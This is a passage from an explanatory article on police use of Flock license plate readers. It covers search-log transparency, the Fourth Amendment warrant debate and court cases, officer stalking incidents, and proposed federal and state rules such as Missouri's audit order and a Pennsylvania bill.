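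Flock is more clearly responsible for the lack of old versions. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of websites, has no copies of Flock's portals or main site. The ACLU cites a report that Flock had excluded its site from the archive. Since a portal covers only the past 30 days, residents who want to compare this year's searches with last year's have to save the figures themselves. The ACLU needed its own screenshots to prove that Newport had removed its list.

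Even a complete set of monthly totals would not have exposed the officer in Haines City, because his 700 searches come to about 32 a month, too few to stand out in a busy department. Reporters caught officers by reading logs of individual searches. Agencies can publish such a log on their portal, but the ACLU found only two in Rhode Island that did, Foster and Newport.

A log that includes plates could warn a suspect or reveal whom detectives are interested in, so police have some reason for caution. Agencies could replace each officer's name and each plate with a code that stays the same across searches. Anyone reading the log would see that one user had searched for one car 700 times, without learning whose car it was. Removing the names and plates, as Flock began doing in some logs in December 2025, also protects investigations, but it hides repeated searches like these.

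### Should police need a warrant?

All of these checks let the police decide whether to search. Robert Frommer, an attorney at the Institute for Justice, called the August changes "window dressing" for this reason. He wants police to have to get a warrant from a judge before they search.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Courts have long held that drivers can't expect privacy on a public road, where anyone can see their car and read its plate. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records. The legal dispute over Flock is largely about whether using a network of plate readers is more like watching a public road or obtaining phone location records.

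Courts have disagreed about whether police in Norfolk, Virginia, need a warrant to use Flock data. In 2024, a state judge excluded Flock evidence from a robbery case, *Commonwealth v. Bell*, because police had obtained it without a warrant. The Court of Appeals of Virginia took the opposite view in another Norfolk case, *Commonwealth v. Church*, in 2025. In the federal lawsuit by two drivers, a judge ruled for the city in January 2026 because its cameras did not capture enough of people's movements. The drivers appealed. Their lawyers at the Institute for Justice also represent residents of San Jose, California, who are suing over that city's plate readers.

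The Supreme Court decided another location case in 2026, *Chatrie v. United States*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Gioino that the ruling requires a warrant for precise location history regardless of how much police obtain. He argues the principle could extend to plate reader networks large enough to reconstruct a person's daily life.

If courts accept this, it would weaken one argument that Flock's customers might make for the seven-day default, which is that a week of scattered pictures reveals too little to count as a search. In Bowman's reading of *Chatrie*, the amount of data no longer matters. Cities would still have a good answer, since a phone goes into its owner's home and bedroom, while a plate reader records a car on a public street. *Chatrie* doesn't settle which of these differences matters more for plate readers, so courts would have to decide.

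The practical argument against requiring warrants is that police often need the data before they have enough evidence to get one. After the Brown University shooting, investigators could hardly have shown a judge probable cause to search the history of a particular car, because they were using Flock to find out which car it was. Courts allow searches without a warrant in emergencies, an exception that would probably have covered a gunman on the run but would not cover most burglaries.

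EFF's proposal avoids much of this problem because it would require a warrant only for searches of a specific vehicle's past records. An officer could still look for blue hatchbacks near a burglary. If that search produced a plate, the officer would have some evidence to show a judge before looking up the car's other journeys. The rule would also cover the typical stalking case, since a man tracking his ex-wife already knows her plate. It would slow some honest investigations, and Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, warned the Post that strict limits could "chill the use of them altogether".

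Requiring warrants would do less to prevent stalking than the Institute for Justice suggests, unless Flock also changed its software. The usual penalty for searching without a warrant is that prosecutors can't use the evidence in court. That matters to a detective who wants a conviction, but not to an officer who is stalking someone. To stop that officer, Flock would have to block the search until he entered a warrant number and somebody checked it. Case codes need the same check because an officer can borrow a number from another case, though falsely claiming to have a judge's permission would be much riskier.

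Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Fortune that Flock's changes were "better than the opposite" but that the minimum includes judicial checks on access. Chuck Wexler, who runs the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank, thinks police departments' own policies are more likely to strike a balance than changes by companies such as Flock. The cases so far make his view hard to accept when a department's own chief is misusing the system.

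### Bills in Congress and rules in the states

No federal law governs how police use plate readers. Seets describes proposals in Congress that range from tighter regulation to a possible ban. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley have presented the Ban Flock Act. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who questioned Flock about its network, has announced a Stop Flock Abuse Act, which would set safeguards for AI-powered cameras.

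House Republicans also filed at least two bills in July. One proposal would restrict federal agencies from buying or using certain automated surveillance technology, according to Watford, who covers state policy for Stateline. That limit would not affect the stalking cases, which involve local police.

On 30 September 2026, Missouri Governor Mike Kehoe issued an executive order that requires officers to state a legitimate purpose for each search and agencies to audit their searches every month. Lartey (2026), in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*, reports that Kehoe, a Republican who supports the cameras, wants lawmakers to write the order into law, with "very serious consequences" for violations. Monthly audits would have given the Haines City department about 22 chances to notice one officer's searches for one car, but it might still have missed them, depending on how the auditors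 chose which searches to read.

Wyoming lawmakers have considered stricter rules that would let cameras record only the plate and, like New Hampshire's law, require police to delete most records within three minutes.

Penalties differ just as much. In San Jose, police said an officer had searched for a woman who accused his cousin of domestic violence, and that he then told the cousin where she was. The department fired him, but prosecutors did not charge him, at least partly because California's laws on unauthorised searches don't cover plate reader data.

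A bipartisan group in Pennsylvania plans a bill that would require documented reasons and audit trails for searches, set civil penalties for unauthorised access, and let people harmed by misuse sue. The right to sue could help someone like Marci Bakely, who had no safe way to complain to the department her stalker ran. She would still need to find out about the searches first, and the police would keep the logs.
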